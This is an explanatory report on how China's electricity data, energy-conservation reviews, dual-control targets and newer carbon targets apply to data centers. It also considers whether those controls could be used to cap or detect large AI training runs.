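# China's Electricity Controls on Data Centers as a Way to Cap or Monitor AI Training

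## How much electricity does AI computing use in China, and who controls it?

China's government controls the electricity that data centers use in several ways. Officials review a new data center's expected energy use before construction may start. They set rules for its efficiency and for the share of its electricity that must come from sources such as wind and solar. State-owned companies connect it to the grid and read its meter. China built these controls for energy and climate policy, but the government might also be able to use them to limit very large AI training runs, or at least detect them. That possibility interests people who want governments to restrain the development of advanced AI, though it is not existing policy. Whether it is realistic depends a good deal on how much electricity AI computing uses and who holds which powers over it.

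### Power, energy and computing

A data center is a building or campus full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Chinese officials often call it a "computing center." Data centers are used both to train AI models and to run them. A training run is the long computation, often on thousands of chips at once, that produces a model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A training run's size is usually measured in total FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

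Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), and energy is the amount it uses over time, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), gigawatt-hours (GWh, a million kWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh). A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2.4 GWh a day and 876 GWh a year. Chinese energy rules use tonnes of coal equivalent (tce). By heat content, 1 tce is about 8,137 kWh, so the same site uses roughly 108,000 tce a year. A second conversion gives a larger number because it counts the coal a power station would burn to generate the electricity. For the biggest projects in certain sectors, Zhejiang province's draft *Implementing Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* uses whichever result is higher.

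An official with an annual energy target cares about the total energy used, while a grid operator cares about the power drawn at each instant, because supply has to match it. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026) quotes Wang Zesen, an engineer at a State Grid subsidiary, who complains that the industry talks mostly about energy volume when the hard problem on the grid is instantaneous power.

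Electricity use tracks computing because a busy chip draws a fairly predictable amount of power and performs a fairly predictable number of operations per second. Double the number of chips, or the hours they run, and both the FLOP and the electricity double. Cooling and other equipment add an overhead, which engineers express as power usage effectiveness (PUE): the facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, with 1.0 as the ideal. So, roughly:

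facility energy (kWh) = (FLOP performed ÷ FLOP per kWh of the servers) × PUE

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) similarly estimates the total electricity use of data centers from the power draw of conventional and AI servers.

The amount of computing done per kilowatt-hour varies widely. According to Global Neighbours' *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid*, the average PUE in China was 1.48 in 2023, while the most advanced facilities now reach 1.04. Moving the same computing from an average site to one of the best would cut its electricity use by about 30%. Utilization varies even more. Zhao and colleagues found that some Chinese centers reach 80% utilization immediately while others stay at 10% to 20% for years, and servers draw some power even when they do little. Better chips and software also reduce the electricity needed. The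 International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year. Electricity use is therefore a decent guide to computing at one site with known equipment, but a poor one across sites or years.

### The national totals

China's computing centers used 170 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to a figure announced in May 2026 by the National Energy Administration (NEA), which plans and supervises the energy sector. *Computing Centers Used 170 Billion kWh Last Year* (Liao Ruiling, 2026), published in the People's Daily, reported that this was 1.6% of national consumption. It is equivalent to an average draw of about 19 GW.

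That total covers all computing, from bank records and video streaming to AI, and the NEA did not report AI's share separately, let alone training's. The available evidence is only indirect. The agency counted 42 clusters of the 10,000-chip class in 2025. In Guizhou, a southwestern province with one of the largest concentrations of data centers, AI computing made up 98% of computing capacity by the end of October 2026, according to *The Digital Economy Is Becoming a New Engine* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV. AI's share of the electricity is probably lower than 98% even there, because the industry normally measures capacity in operations per second, and AI chips perform far more operations per watt than ordinary processors.

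Most of the growth is in the national hubs, eight regions that the government chose for data center clusters under its "East Data, West Computing" program. The program was launched in 2022 to steer computing toward the energy-rich west. Electricity use at the hubs grew by about 39.5% a year over the past three years, to 2.7 times its earlier level. Wang Yunshan (2026), in *China Has Built 42 Ten-Thousand-Card Computing Clusters*, reports annual growth of 66.5% in the Inner Mongolia hub and 33.3% in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub.

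More recent figures cover a narrower category. The NEA's *National Electricity Use up 3.7% in January–October 2026* (2026) puts "internet data services" at 89.2 TWh for those ten months, up 40.8% on a year earlier, out of 8,944 TWh for the whole country. That implies the category used about 63 TWh in the same months of 2025, well under half the pace implied by the 170 TWh count. The category evidently leaves out many computing centers, so comparing the two series would wrongly suggest that electricity use fell. Growth in the narrower series has slowed a little, from 44% in the first half of the year, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026), to 34.7% in October.

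The national share is under 2%, but local shares can be very large. In Datong, a northern city long known for coal, Zhao and colleagues report that computing used more than 6 TWh in 2025, overtaking the coal sector and making up 26.2% of the local grid's load. In nearby Zhangjiakou, data centers use almost 30% of the city's power. In Gui'an New Area, Guizhou's main cluster, data centers used 3.4 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, and CCTV reports that computing accounted for more than 60% of the growth in electricity use there. Local officials and grid engineers in such places are unlikely to overlook the sector.

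The NEA expects computing to use 800 TWh by 2030, about 6% of national consumption. Wang Yueyang (2026), in *Three "New" Features of the National Energy Situation*, reported that the agency repeated this forecast in October. Reaching 800 TWh from 170 TWh would require growth of about 36% a year for five years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts nearly as much in *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh*. The forecast from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, is in the middle of the range. Rystad Energy's, in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, is far lower, as was the IEA's in *Energy demand from AI*, which projected an increase of about 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030. The IEA's starting point was about 100 TWh, according to Ye (2025), in *How China is managing the rising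 energy demand from data centres*.

| Forecaster | Recent use (TWh) | Forecast for 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| NEA | 170 (2025) | 800 |
| Wood Mackenzie | about 200 (2025, implied) | 774 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in Zhao and colleagues | 196 (2025) | 500, or 700 if AI growth is explosive |
| Rystad Energy | about 120 (2025, implied) | 289 |
| IEA | about 100 (2024) | about 275 |

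The forecasts differ partly because forecasters count different things. Rystad based its 289 TWh on projects that companies had already announced and expects more to follow, so the figure is closer to a minimum than a best guess. The IEA projection dates from 2025. In its 2026 update, the IEA projects that data centers worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030. If China used 800 TWh, that would leave 150 TWh for the rest of the world, less than the growth the IEA projects for the United States alone. Either the NEA counts a lot of electricity use that the IEA leaves out, or the two agencies have quite different expectations for China.

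Official Chinese figures have also varied. Ye notes that a 2021 article on the State Council's website put data center use in 2020 at 200 TWh, while later government figures put it at 77 TWh in 2022. The later figures projected 400 TWh for 2030, half of what the NEA now expects. Use is probably between 100 and 200 TWh and growing fast, but no single figure for 2030 is very reliable.

Even under the high forecast, computing would not be the main use of electricity in China. An NEA official expects national consumption to grow by around 600 TWh a year through 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). By the NEA's figures, computing would account for about a fifth of that growth.

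### Why electricity interests people who want limits on AI training

A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 MW, by the IEA's figures, while a large AI center can exceed 100 MW and use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. Whole campuses may eventually need gigawatts. Loads that large are hard to hide from the power company that supplies and meters them. China Southern Power Grid tracks the electricity use of several hundred data centers across its territory, according to Xinhua's *Economic Momentum Seen through Electricity Use* (2026). *Computing's Electricity Use Hits a New High* (Chen Shiyi, 2026) gives figures for 307 data centers in Guangdong province and reports that Shenzhen's data centers used 273 GWh from May 1 to 27, 2026. That is an average draw of about 420 MW across the city, so a single new 100 MW cluster running at full power would have raised it by almost a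 quarter.

Electricity is also hard to stockpile. A company that expects restrictions on AI chips can buy them early, but it can't store a year's electricity. At the end of September 2026, all of China's "new-type" storage, which is mostly batteries, could hold 435 GWh (National Energy Administration briefing, 2026). The country's computing centers used about 466 GWh on an average day in 2025. Fully charged and used for nothing else, that storage could supply the centers at that rate for about 22 hours.

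Chinese computing companies mostly rely on the grid and may not even employ energy specialists, as one expert remarks in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). In the United States, developers facing long waits for a grid connection are building gas plants on site. The grid is therefore a better point of control in China than in a country where the biggest users are starting to generate their own power. The main drawback, according to the same article, is that grid operators can read meters and monitor substations but cannot see what the servers are doing. A meter reading alone is not enough to tell a training run from a busy day of inference.

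### Who decides what

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning ministry, writes the rules under which officials approve or refuse a project's expected energy use, currently the *Measures for the Energy Conservation Examination and Carbon Emission Assessment*. The NDRC reviews only the largest projects. Provinces, cities and counties divide up the rest by size, mostly through their own development and reform commissions, which follow NDRC rules but belong to the local government. The Shaanxi Development and Reform Commission's *Implementing Measures* (2025) bar developers from starting construction without a successful review and from operating a plant built without one. City planners also have energy targets to meet. In Shenzhen, their duties include setting and carrying out energy consumption goals, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

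The NEA, which works under the NDRC, decides national energy plans and policies and supervises the electricity market, according to the State Council's *National Energy Administration* (2014). It is also the source of most of the consumption figures above. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the data center industry and decides how inspectors check its efficiency. Its *Handbook for Special Inspections of Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2024) has companies check themselves and sets the method for calculating a site's measured PUE. The newer National Data Administration shares responsibility for where data centers go with the NDRC, NEA and MIIT under the 2024 *Special Action Plan for the Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centers*.

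Two state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid. China Southern Power Grid serves Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan, and State Grid serves most of the rest. They decide how and when a data center is connected, and they operate the lines and meters afterward. The notable exception is western Inner Mongolia, where a separate regional company runs the Mengxi grid. It supplies Ulanqab, a large data center cluster in the faster-growing of the two hubs for which the NEA gives separate figures. The NEA supervises the grid companies under the State Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Power Supply Supervision Measures* (2009), which the NDRC amended in 2024. Those rules require a supplier to build enough capacity to meet demand in its area, so a grid company must ordinarily deliver electricity to its customers, including data centers.

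## What is dual control, and what is replacing it?

Dual control was China's system of limits on each province's total energy use and its energy intensity, which is energy use per unit of GDP. Officials can review data centers one at a time without limiting how many get built. A cap needs a total that officials can divide up, and dual control provided one from 2016 to 2025. Carbon emissions targets are now replacing it, and they restrict data centers that run on wind and solar power far less.

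The intensity target is the older of the two, dating to the five-year plan that began in 2006 (Dong and Feng, 2021, *China's "dual-control" implementation*). Five-year plans set out the central government's main economic and social targets. The 2016–2020 plan added a cap on total energy use of 5 billion tce in 2020 and included a target of cutting intensity by 15%. According to S&P Global (2021), China stayed under the cap but cut intensity by only 13.2%. The 2021–2025 plan set a target of a further 13.5% cut.

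### From a national target to a single project

The NDRC's *Scheme for Improving the Dual Control of Energy Intensity and Total Energy Consumption*, released on September 16, 2021, describes the system in detail. The central government set five-year targets and divided them among the provinces, taking into account each one's level of development, industries, energy resources and past results. Each province had to meet a basic intensity target and earned rewards for meeting a tougher one. Provinces then set their own annual targets and filed them with the NDRC.

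A new project's energy use counted in full toward the total, while its effect on intensity depended on how much GDP it produced. In a province that uses 0.5 tce per 10,000 yuan of GDP, a data center drawing a steady 100 MW, or 108,000 tce a year, would have to add roughly 2.2 billion yuan of GDP annually to keep the province's intensity unchanged, and more if the province was supposed to lower it.

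Provinces managed total energy use as a budget. They could make room for new projects by closing inefficient plants, and some projects had to show where their energy allowance would come from before officials would approve them. Inner Mongolia, now home to one of the fastest-growing data center hubs, had very little room in its budget. Li, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control*, calculate that the region's energy intensity rose between 2015 and 2020, when it was supposed to fall. In 2021 the region drafted *Safeguard Measures for Meeting the Dual-Control Targets*, which limited that year's growth in energy use to about 5 million tce, or 1.9%, and divided it among its cities. Energy-intensive projects without a quota would fail their energy conservation review before construction.

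A 100 MW data center would have taken about 2% of that year's allowance for the whole region, and a 1 GW campus more than a fifth. If officials had used the larger conversion factor, based on coal burned at power stations (roughly 300 grams per kWh), the campus would have taken more than half. The draft's refusal rule was probably aimed at heavy industry, since "energy-intensive" in Chinese policy usually means sectors such as steel, cement and chemicals. But a data center's electricity still counted toward the regional total, however officials classified the project.

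The targets had force because they affected officials' careers. Fishman (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, compares the annual scoring of provinces to a report card. Under the 2021 scheme, the results went to the State Council, China's cabinet, and then to the departments that manage officials, which were to use them as an important basis for judging provincial leaders. A province that missed its basic intensity target faced public criticism and a deadline to improve. If it was far behind and had made little effort, the responsible officials could be punished. The NDRC also told lagging provinces to slow or restrict approvals of energy-intensive projects, and to allow new ones only if they cut at least as much energy use elsewhere.

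The scheme also contained several ways around the cap. The central government kept quota in reserve for major national projects, and it could deduct the energy use of projects approved by the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. A province short of quota could buy some from one with a surplus, provided it still met its basic intensity target. A province that met its tougher intensity target was not assessed on its total energy use. Within their budgets, provinces were to give priority to households, modern services, high-tech industries and advanced manufacturing. An AI data center with strong political backing would have had a good chance of an exemption.

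### The rationing of 2021

On June 3, 2021, the NDRC published its first quarterly review of the provinces. Only 10 of 30 had met their goals for the first quarter, according to Reuters' *China warns two thirds of regions for missing energy targets* (2021). The recovery from the pandemic was unusually energy-intensive because factories were booming while services lagged. Electricity use grew 17% in the first half of the year, according to Dong and Feng.

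In August, the NDRC's second review, *Barometer of the achievement of dual control targets for energy consumption* (2021), gave nine provinces a red warning, the top level, because their energy intensity had risen. Eight provinces got a red warning for total energy use. Red meant the situation was "very severe". Seven provinces were on both lists, including Guangdong and Jiangsu, two of the country's main manufacturing provinces. The NDRC also ordered cities in the nine provinces rated red for intensity to suspend energy reviews of "two-high" projects (high energy use and high emissions) for the rest of 2021 if the city's own intensity had risen. Major projects in national plans were exempt.

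Power cuts spread in September 2021. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021) reported that around 20 provinces were affected and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that the outages had hit 44% of China's industrial activity. Households in the northeast lost electricity without notice. The South China Morning Post's *China's carbon neutral goal* describes heating, lifts and traffic lights going off.

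Dual control was only partly to blame for the outages. Coal was scarce and expensive, and the state held electricity prices down, so many power plants were losing money and cut their output. Dong and Feng think the coal shortfall was probably the main cause, and S&P Global's analysis says the energy targets triggered problems that had been building for months. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *China's power crisis* attributes the outages to both mixed signals from Beijing and distorted prices. The causes also differed by region. Carbon Brief cites reporting by the Chinese magazine Caijing that governments in Jiangsu, Yunnan and Zhejiang ordered factories to cut back to meet their energy targets, while Guangdong, Hunan and Anhui were short of power. The 44% estimate covers all outages, so it doesn't measure the effect of dual control alone.

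The power cuts in Jiangsu, Yunnan and Zhejiang are the best evidence of how forceful the targets were. The NDRC's August notice froze some approvals and told provinces to take "strong measures" to meet their targets, but it did not order power cuts. The provinces chose to make them within weeks, in some places without any shortage. E3G's *Will China's power crunch shift its climate policy?* (2022) notes that provinces had rationed power to meet energy targets before, mostly affecting industry, but never on this scale.

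Beijing then had to rein in the provinces. The Party leadership had already warned against "campaign-style" carbon cuts at a meeting in late July (You, 2021, *China issues new 'single-game' instructions to guide its climate action*), but that warning evidently changed behavior less than the red ratings did. On October 8 the State Council ordered provinces to stop halting or limiting production in a "cookie-cutter approach" and pushed coal mines and power plants to produce more (State Council, 2021, *China to boost energy supply to ensure people's basic living needs*). Premier Li Keqiang repeated the criticism that weekend at a meeting of the National Energy Commission, which *China power crisis* (Tang) describes as the year's highest-level meeting on coal supply and carbon neutrality. *Double-Control Goals of Local Energy Consumption* (Xuan, 2021), a report from the State Council's think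 tank, concluded that some local authorities had relied too heavily on cutting or stopping production.

The episode suggests that energy targets tied to officials' careers can make provinces act quickly but are a crude way to restrain any particular activity. The targets set how much energy provinces had to save and left their leaders to decide where. The approval freeze was much narrower, applying only to "two-high" projects in named cities. Data centers would mostly have escaped it, since the term usually refers to coal power and heavy industry. If Beijing had wanted to limit AI training in 2021, tightening the provincial totals would probably have shut down steel mills and cement plants before it affected data centers. The central government reversed course about three weeks after publishing the September scheme, once the economic costs became obvious.

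### When renewable power stopped counting

The limit on total energy use also had a design flaw. It penalized provinces for growing on clean power, because a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm counted against a province's allowance just as one from a coal plant did. Guangxi was on both red lists in August 2021. According to Li and colleagues, it had also missed its energy-intensity target for 2016–2020, yet its carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by 2% over those years, while most provinces' emissions rose.

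Renewable electricity stopped counting toward provinces' energy consumption totals in stages. The September 2021 scheme excluded some of it, and only for provinces that beat a renewable energy target. On October 8 the State Council promised to leave newly added renewable energy out of the total "within a certain period of time," and in December the annual conference at which leaders set economic policy repeated the decision, according to the NDRC's commentary on the rule that followed. That rule, the *Notice on Further Excluding New Renewable Energy Consumption from Total Energy Consumption Control*, is dated August 15, 2022. For 2021–2025, it deducted growth in renewable power use since 2020 from the totals used to assess provinces. Provinces had to prove their use with green electricity certificates, which wind, solar and other renewable generators receive for the power they produce.

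The 2022 notice excluded renewable power from a province's energy total but not from its energy intensity, so a wind-powered data center could still raise the province's intensity. That changed on February 2, 2024, with another notice, described in China Policy's *green electricity certificates to help energy intensity target*. Mysteel, a commodities information company, explains that non-fossil energy, which includes nuclear power, would now count toward neither target. The change made the 13.5% goal easier to reach, and China Policy's *revised calculation method makes energy intensity target 'achievable'* points out that it left room for higher emissions.

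| Period | Does new renewable power count toward a province's total energy use? | Does it count toward energy intensity? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 to January 2024 | No, for growth above the 2020 baseline | Yes |
| February 2024 to 2025 | No | No |
| 2026 to 2030 | Total energy use is not one of the main indicators | No binding national target |

Local rules followed. Inner Mongolia's 2024 *Measures to Establish Mandatory Renewable Power Consumption by Energy-Intensive Enterprises* let new energy-intensive projects go ahead without a full energy quota if they ran mainly on electricity, met the region's intensity requirements and got at least half their power from renewables. Under the region's 2021 draft measures, such a project would have failed its review without a quota.

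### Carbon targets since 2024

Excluding most clean energy from the count had already brought the energy targets close to being carbon targets. In July 2024 the State Council's General Office issued a plan to complete the change. China Daily's *Accelerating the Full Transition from Dual Control of Energy Consumption* gives the background, and Enerdata's *China unveils plan for carbon targets and new emission controls* describes the plan's three stages. China was to build up its emissions statistics and monitoring by 2025. From 2026 to 2030, carbon intensity (emissions per unit of GDP) would be the main target and total emissions a secondary one. Total emissions would become the main target only after national emissions had peaked, which China has promised will happen before 2030.

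The five-year plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, followed the first part of that sequence. It replaced the binding energy-intensity target with a binding 17% cut in carbon intensity but set no absolute cap on emissions, as Patel (2026) explains in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the plan. An intensity target alone limits emissions only relative to economic growth. With a 17% cut in intensity, emissions can rise by about 3% over five years if the economy grows by 4.5% a year, and by about 6% if it grows by 5%. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, gave Patel the same range.

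The government also changed how it calculates carbon intensity, which now includes emissions from industrial processes such as cement making. Under the new method, China cut its carbon intensity by 17.7% in 2021–2025, just short of its 18% target. Myllyvirta estimates that the cut was 12% under the old method. Together with the 2024 change to energy intensity, this suggests that Beijing, at least since its experience in 2021, prefers to redefine a target it is about to miss.

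Officials still say that energy saving matters. In April 2026 the Party and government leadership issued a set of *Opinions* on saving energy and cutting carbon emissions, which keep the principle of "conservation first" and order officials to "resolutely curb unreasonable growth in total energy consumption," with stricter control of fossil fuels. In an explanation published by Xinhua (2026), an NDRC official called the energy-saving situation still "fairly grim" and named data centers among the facilities due for energy-saving upgrades. The official also promised support for green computing infrastructure and room for high-quality projects that need to go ahead. The *Opinions* set no number for "unreasonable" growth, so officials have a lot of discretion over which projects the term applies to.

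New rules for scoring the provinces followed within days. Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026) lists five "control indicators": total carbon emissions, the cut in carbon intensity, total coal use, total oil use and the share of non-fossil energy. A province that misses any of them fails the assessment, and the results still feed into decisions about its leaders' careers. Provinces must set their own five-year and annual targets, so they will probably face limits on total emissions even though the national plan has none. Energy efficiency has moved to a second group of "supporting indicators," and a province fails on that group only if it misses three or more, so one missed energy-efficiency indicator would no longer be enough to fail it.

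### A data center under a carbon cap

Under the original system, the 100 MW data center from the earlier example used up its province's allowance at the same rate whatever the source of its electricity. Under carbon targets, its effect depends mostly on that source. Coal power emits very roughly 0.8 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, so running the site entirely on coal power would cause about 700,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If it ran on wind and solar power, its operating emissions would be close to zero.

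On the provincial scorecard, a coal-powered data center increases total emissions and coal use, reduces the non-fossil share in most provinces, and increases carbon intensity unless it produces a lot of GDP. A wind-powered one lowers carbon intensity, because it adds to GDP with almost no emissions, and raises the non-fossil share. A provincial leader worried about the next assessment would have good reason to welcome it, provided the wind power is new. If the data center takes existing wind power from other users who then switch to coal, the province gains nothing.

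Most large data centers will use a mixture of electricity sources. New ones in the national hubs are supposed to use at least 80% green electricity. If coal supplied the other 20%, the 100 MW site would cause about 140,000 tonnes of emissions a year. A fixed emissions cap could therefore allow five times as much computing on that mix as on coal power alone.

Accounting rules could close some of this gap. In June 2026 the NDRC and other agencies issued guidelines under which each kilowatt-hour of non-fossil electricity counts only once and belongs to one user, according to Bloomberg's *China's NDRC Sets Up Accounting Rules for Non-Fossil Power Use* (2026). Certificates must correspond to real flows of electricity that someone uses at the time of generation. Training continues day and night, so a company relying on solar power would have to store some of it, buy wind power as well, or accept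 that part of its supply counts as ordinary grid electricity. The rule will be stricter in practice if officials match supply and demand by the hour rather than over longer periods.

The supply of clean electricity still limits computing, but only loosely. By Fishman's figures, China's low-carbon generation grew by 522 TWh in 2024. Even under the NEA's high forecast for 2030, computing's electricity use would grow by only about a quarter of that amount each year.

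## How does a data center get permission to use energy?

Provincial energy and carbon targets affect an individual data center mainly through the energy conservation review. Before a company starts building, officials examine how much energy the project will use, how efficient it will be and how it will affect local targets. The company may not build or operate the data center without their approval.

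The NDRC issued the current national rules in July 2025 as Order No. 31, and they took effect on September 1, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Provinces write their own detailed versions. Guizhou's *Implementing Measures* (2026) and Inner Mongolia's *Implementing Measures* (2025) are final and cover two of the national hubs. Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Xinjiang have published drafts. The provincial versions share much of their text but differ on who reviews mid-sized projects and who checks them afterward.

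### What Order No. 31 changed

Under the previous rules, the NDRC's *Measures for Energy Conservation Review of Fixed-Asset Investment Projects* (2023), local agencies carried out every review, even for projects that needed the NDRC's investment approval. Under Order No. 31, the NDRC itself reviews projects in "key sectors" that use at least 500,000 tce a year. The order also tightens supervision. China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system* reports that an NDRC official justified the revision partly by citing problems in supervising projects during and after construction.

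Officials now evaluate a project's carbon emissions as well as its energy use, and consider both in their decision. In 2023 the NDRC asked for emissions figures only from projects that could calculate them. Now every NDRC review includes a carbon evaluation, and local agencies must add one for high-emission projects that could make the region's carbon targets harder to meet. Guizhou requires a carbon evaluation for every project that provincial agencies review. An undated draft notice from Shenzhen's planners, apparently older than Order No. 31, would require one for any project using at least 1,000 tce or 5 GWh of electricity a year.

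A data center burns little fuel on site apart from its backup generators, so nearly all its emissions come from the electricity it buys. Officials have a way to count those emissions, since even the short form Inner Mongolia gives to exempt projects has an optional line for emissions from purchased electricity and heat.

Under the 2023 rules, a company that exceeded its approved annual energy use by 10% or more had to apply to amend its approval. Provincial rules under Order No. 31 now treat an excess of more than 10%, in either energy use or carbon emissions, as a breach of the approval. Officials order the company to correct the breach by a deadline and can penalize it if it doesn't.

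For small data centers, though, the rules became slightly looser. Under the 2023 rules, a project avoided a separate review only if it used less than 1,000 tce and less than 5 GWh of electricity a year. For a data center, the electricity limit was the stricter one, since 5 GWh is only about 614 tce, or an average of 0.57 MW. A limit of 1,000 tonnes of coal a year has replaced it, and a data center on grid power doesn't burn coal, so the review now starts at 1,000 tce a year, or an average of about 0.93 MW.

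### Which officials review which projects

The level of government that reviews a project depends mostly on its expected annual energy use. Except at the very top, officials convert electricity by its heat content, so the average power at each threshold is the annual energy in kWh divided by the 8,760 hours in a year:

1,000 tce × 8,137 kWh ÷ 8,760 h = 929 kW, or about 0.93 MW

10,000 tce × 8,137 kWh ÷ 8,760 h = 9,289 kW, or about 9.3 MW

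For the 500,000 tce threshold, officials use whichever of the two conversions, heat content or power-station coal, gives the higher result. At roughly 0.3 kg of coal per kWh, the two methods give:

By heat content: 500,000 tce × 8,137 kWh ÷ 8,760 h = about 464 MW

By power-station coal: 500,000,000 kg ÷ 0.3 kg per kWh ÷ 8,760 h = about 190 MW

A data center reaches the threshold at whichever level of power is lower, so the figure that matters is about 190 MW.

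| Expected energy use per year | Average power | Reviewer in Inner Mongolia | Reviewer in Guizhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tce | Under 0.93 MW | No separate review | No separate review |
| 1,000 to 5,000 tce | 0.93 to 4.6 MW | County | City, in most cases |
| 5,000 to 10,000 tce | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | City | City, in most cases |
| 10,000 tce or more | 9.3 MW or more | Region | Province |
| 500,000 tce or more, in a key sector | About 190 MW or more | NDRC | NDRC |

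A 100 MW AI data center uses electricity with a heat content of about 108,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year, more than ten times the provincial threshold. Counting the coal burned to generate that electricity raises the figure to about 263,000 tce, still well short of the National Development and Reform Commission's threshold.

These figures are averages over the year, and a site's grid connection can be much larger. A site with a 300 MW connection that expects to run at 60% of it would average 180 MW, just below the NDRC's threshold.

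### Are data centers a key sector?

Published rules don't settle whether the NDRC would review a 190 MW data center. The provincial versions leave the list of key sectors to NDRC policy, and Xinjiang's draft *Implementing Measures* (2026) still did so in July 2026.

There is some precedent for including data centers. In October 2021 the NDRC issued energy-efficiency action plans for key industries, and S&P Global (2021) listed data centers among them, along with steel and cement. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Notice on Organizing the 2026 Industrial Energy-Saving Inspections* (2026) named computing facilities as a key sector. But those inspections follow a program of the industry ministry, MIIT, and do not affect who reviews new projects.

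The NDRC's recent documents suggest the opposite. S&P Global's *China mandates energy efficiency compliance for 9 heavy industries by 2028* (2026) lists the nine key industries for which the NDRC set efficiency deadlines in June 2026. The list includes steel, cement, oil refining and coal power, but not data centers. The central leadership's April 2026 *Opinions* likewise discuss computing facilities under digital infrastructure, separately from key industries such as steel and chemicals, according to LexisNexis' *China to Advance Energy Conservation and Carbon Reduction at a Higher Level*. Mysteel's *Carbon emission targets to be a hard stop for new project approvals* (2025) predicts that Order No. 31 will set stricter requirements for steel, chemicals, cement and nonferrous metals, and does not mention data centers. Climate Cooperation China's *Carbon evaluation added to energy reviews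 for investment projects* omits the sector condition, probably as a simplification.

Provinces probably still approve even the largest data centers. The NDRC could change that fairly easily, because it decides the sectors by policy and can add one without amending the order.

### From energy report to decision

A company planning a 100 MW data center in Inner Mongolia would start with an energy report, which it must commission from a consultant if it lacks the expertise to write one. The report covers the site's layout, equipment and energy meters. It estimates annual energy use by source, including how much will be renewable and how the company will secure that supply. It also gives energy use and emissions per unit of output and per yuan of value added, compares them with official standards and the best in the industry, and describes planned energy-saving measures. It estimates the project's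 effect on local targets. The company signs a statement taking responsibility for the report's accuracy.

The company files its report on the region's online platform, while the city government sends the region a formal request and its own preliminary opinion. A city that wants the data center can therefore back it from the start. The regional agency has three working days to ask for anything missing, and if it doesn't, the application counts as accepted.

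The agency then hires a technical institution to assess the report. Assessors have seven working days, not counting time the company spends on revisions, and the agency has another 12 to decide. It can add 10 more in complicated cases. Without revisions or an extension, a company could have its answer in about four weeks. The government pays for the assessment and doesn't charge the company for the review.

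Other places have stricter assessment rules. Beijing's draft rules call for a panel of at least five senior experts in most cases, and bar the assessing institution from taking money from the developer or assessing a report it helped write. Xinjiang's draft gives developers 20 working days to make the changes that assessors ask for, with a possible extension of 10. A developer that misses the deadline without good reason fails the review.

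Officials consider whether the project complies with energy law and policy, whether its equipment meets mandatory efficiency standards, whether its energy-saving measures are practical and whether its figures are accurate. Where they evaluate carbon, they also consider the project's effect on the area's emissions targets.

The policies that apply to data centers include the 2024 *Special Action Plan*, which says a city should generally not plan new large data centers if its existing ones have run for over a year with less than half their rack space in use. A reviewer could refuse a project for that reason, even if it were efficient.

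Some provinces have also spelled out when officials must refuse a project. Under Beijing's draft, assessors would have to reject a project whose total energy use and emissions don't meet the requirements of the area where it is located. Under Shanghai's milder second draft (2025), officials would refuse a project with a major effect on local emissions only if the company had no practical plan to reduce them. Beijing's wording gives officials more room to turn down an efficient data center simply because it is too big.

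### Construction, checks and penalties

An approval lapses if the company doesn't start building within two years. Shaanxi's rules define the start of construction as breaking ground for permanent works. Surveying, leveling the site and bringing in water and electricity don't count, so a company can prepare its site and set up temporary water and power while officials are still reviewing the project. If a project consists only of buying equipment, it starts when the equipment has arrived and installation begins.

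Upgrades can also need a review, which could matter for a company that fills an existing hall with AI servers. If an upgrade leaves the location, main processes and main equipment unchanged, officials count only the extra energy it will use. Otherwise they count the project's full consumption. Replacing ordinary servers with AI servers looks like a change of main equipment, but the rules don't mention servers, and the drafters probably had factories in mind.

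Before a data center opens, an acceptance check must confirm that its equipment, energy-saving technology and meters match what the company promised. If the project needs a trial run, the check can generally take place up to six months after the trial starts. In Guizhou, the agency that approved the project either inspects it or hires a third party. In Shaanxi, city officials check provincially approved projects above 100,000 tce, or about 93 MW. Companies check most smaller projects themselves and file the results, so the operator of an 80 MW AI data center would certify its own compliance. According to an explanatory note on Beijing's planned procedure, a company whose project fails must fix the problems and have it checked again.

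The check can confirm what the company has installed, but a full year's energy use is known only after a year of operation, so local agencies collect energy figures from operating projects and carry out random inspections. Beijing's checks in late 2025 included data center projects and found no violations at them, according to the commission's published results. Under Shanghai's draft, the power company would also regularly send each project's connection details and consumption to a city carbon platform.

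Combined with the 10% rule, these figures could make an approval a rough ceiling on a site's annual energy use. A data center approved for 876 GWh, equivalent to a steady 100 MW over the year, would be in breach above about 964 GWh. Because the ceiling applies to the whole year, the company could run at full power for several months and at lower power for the rest.

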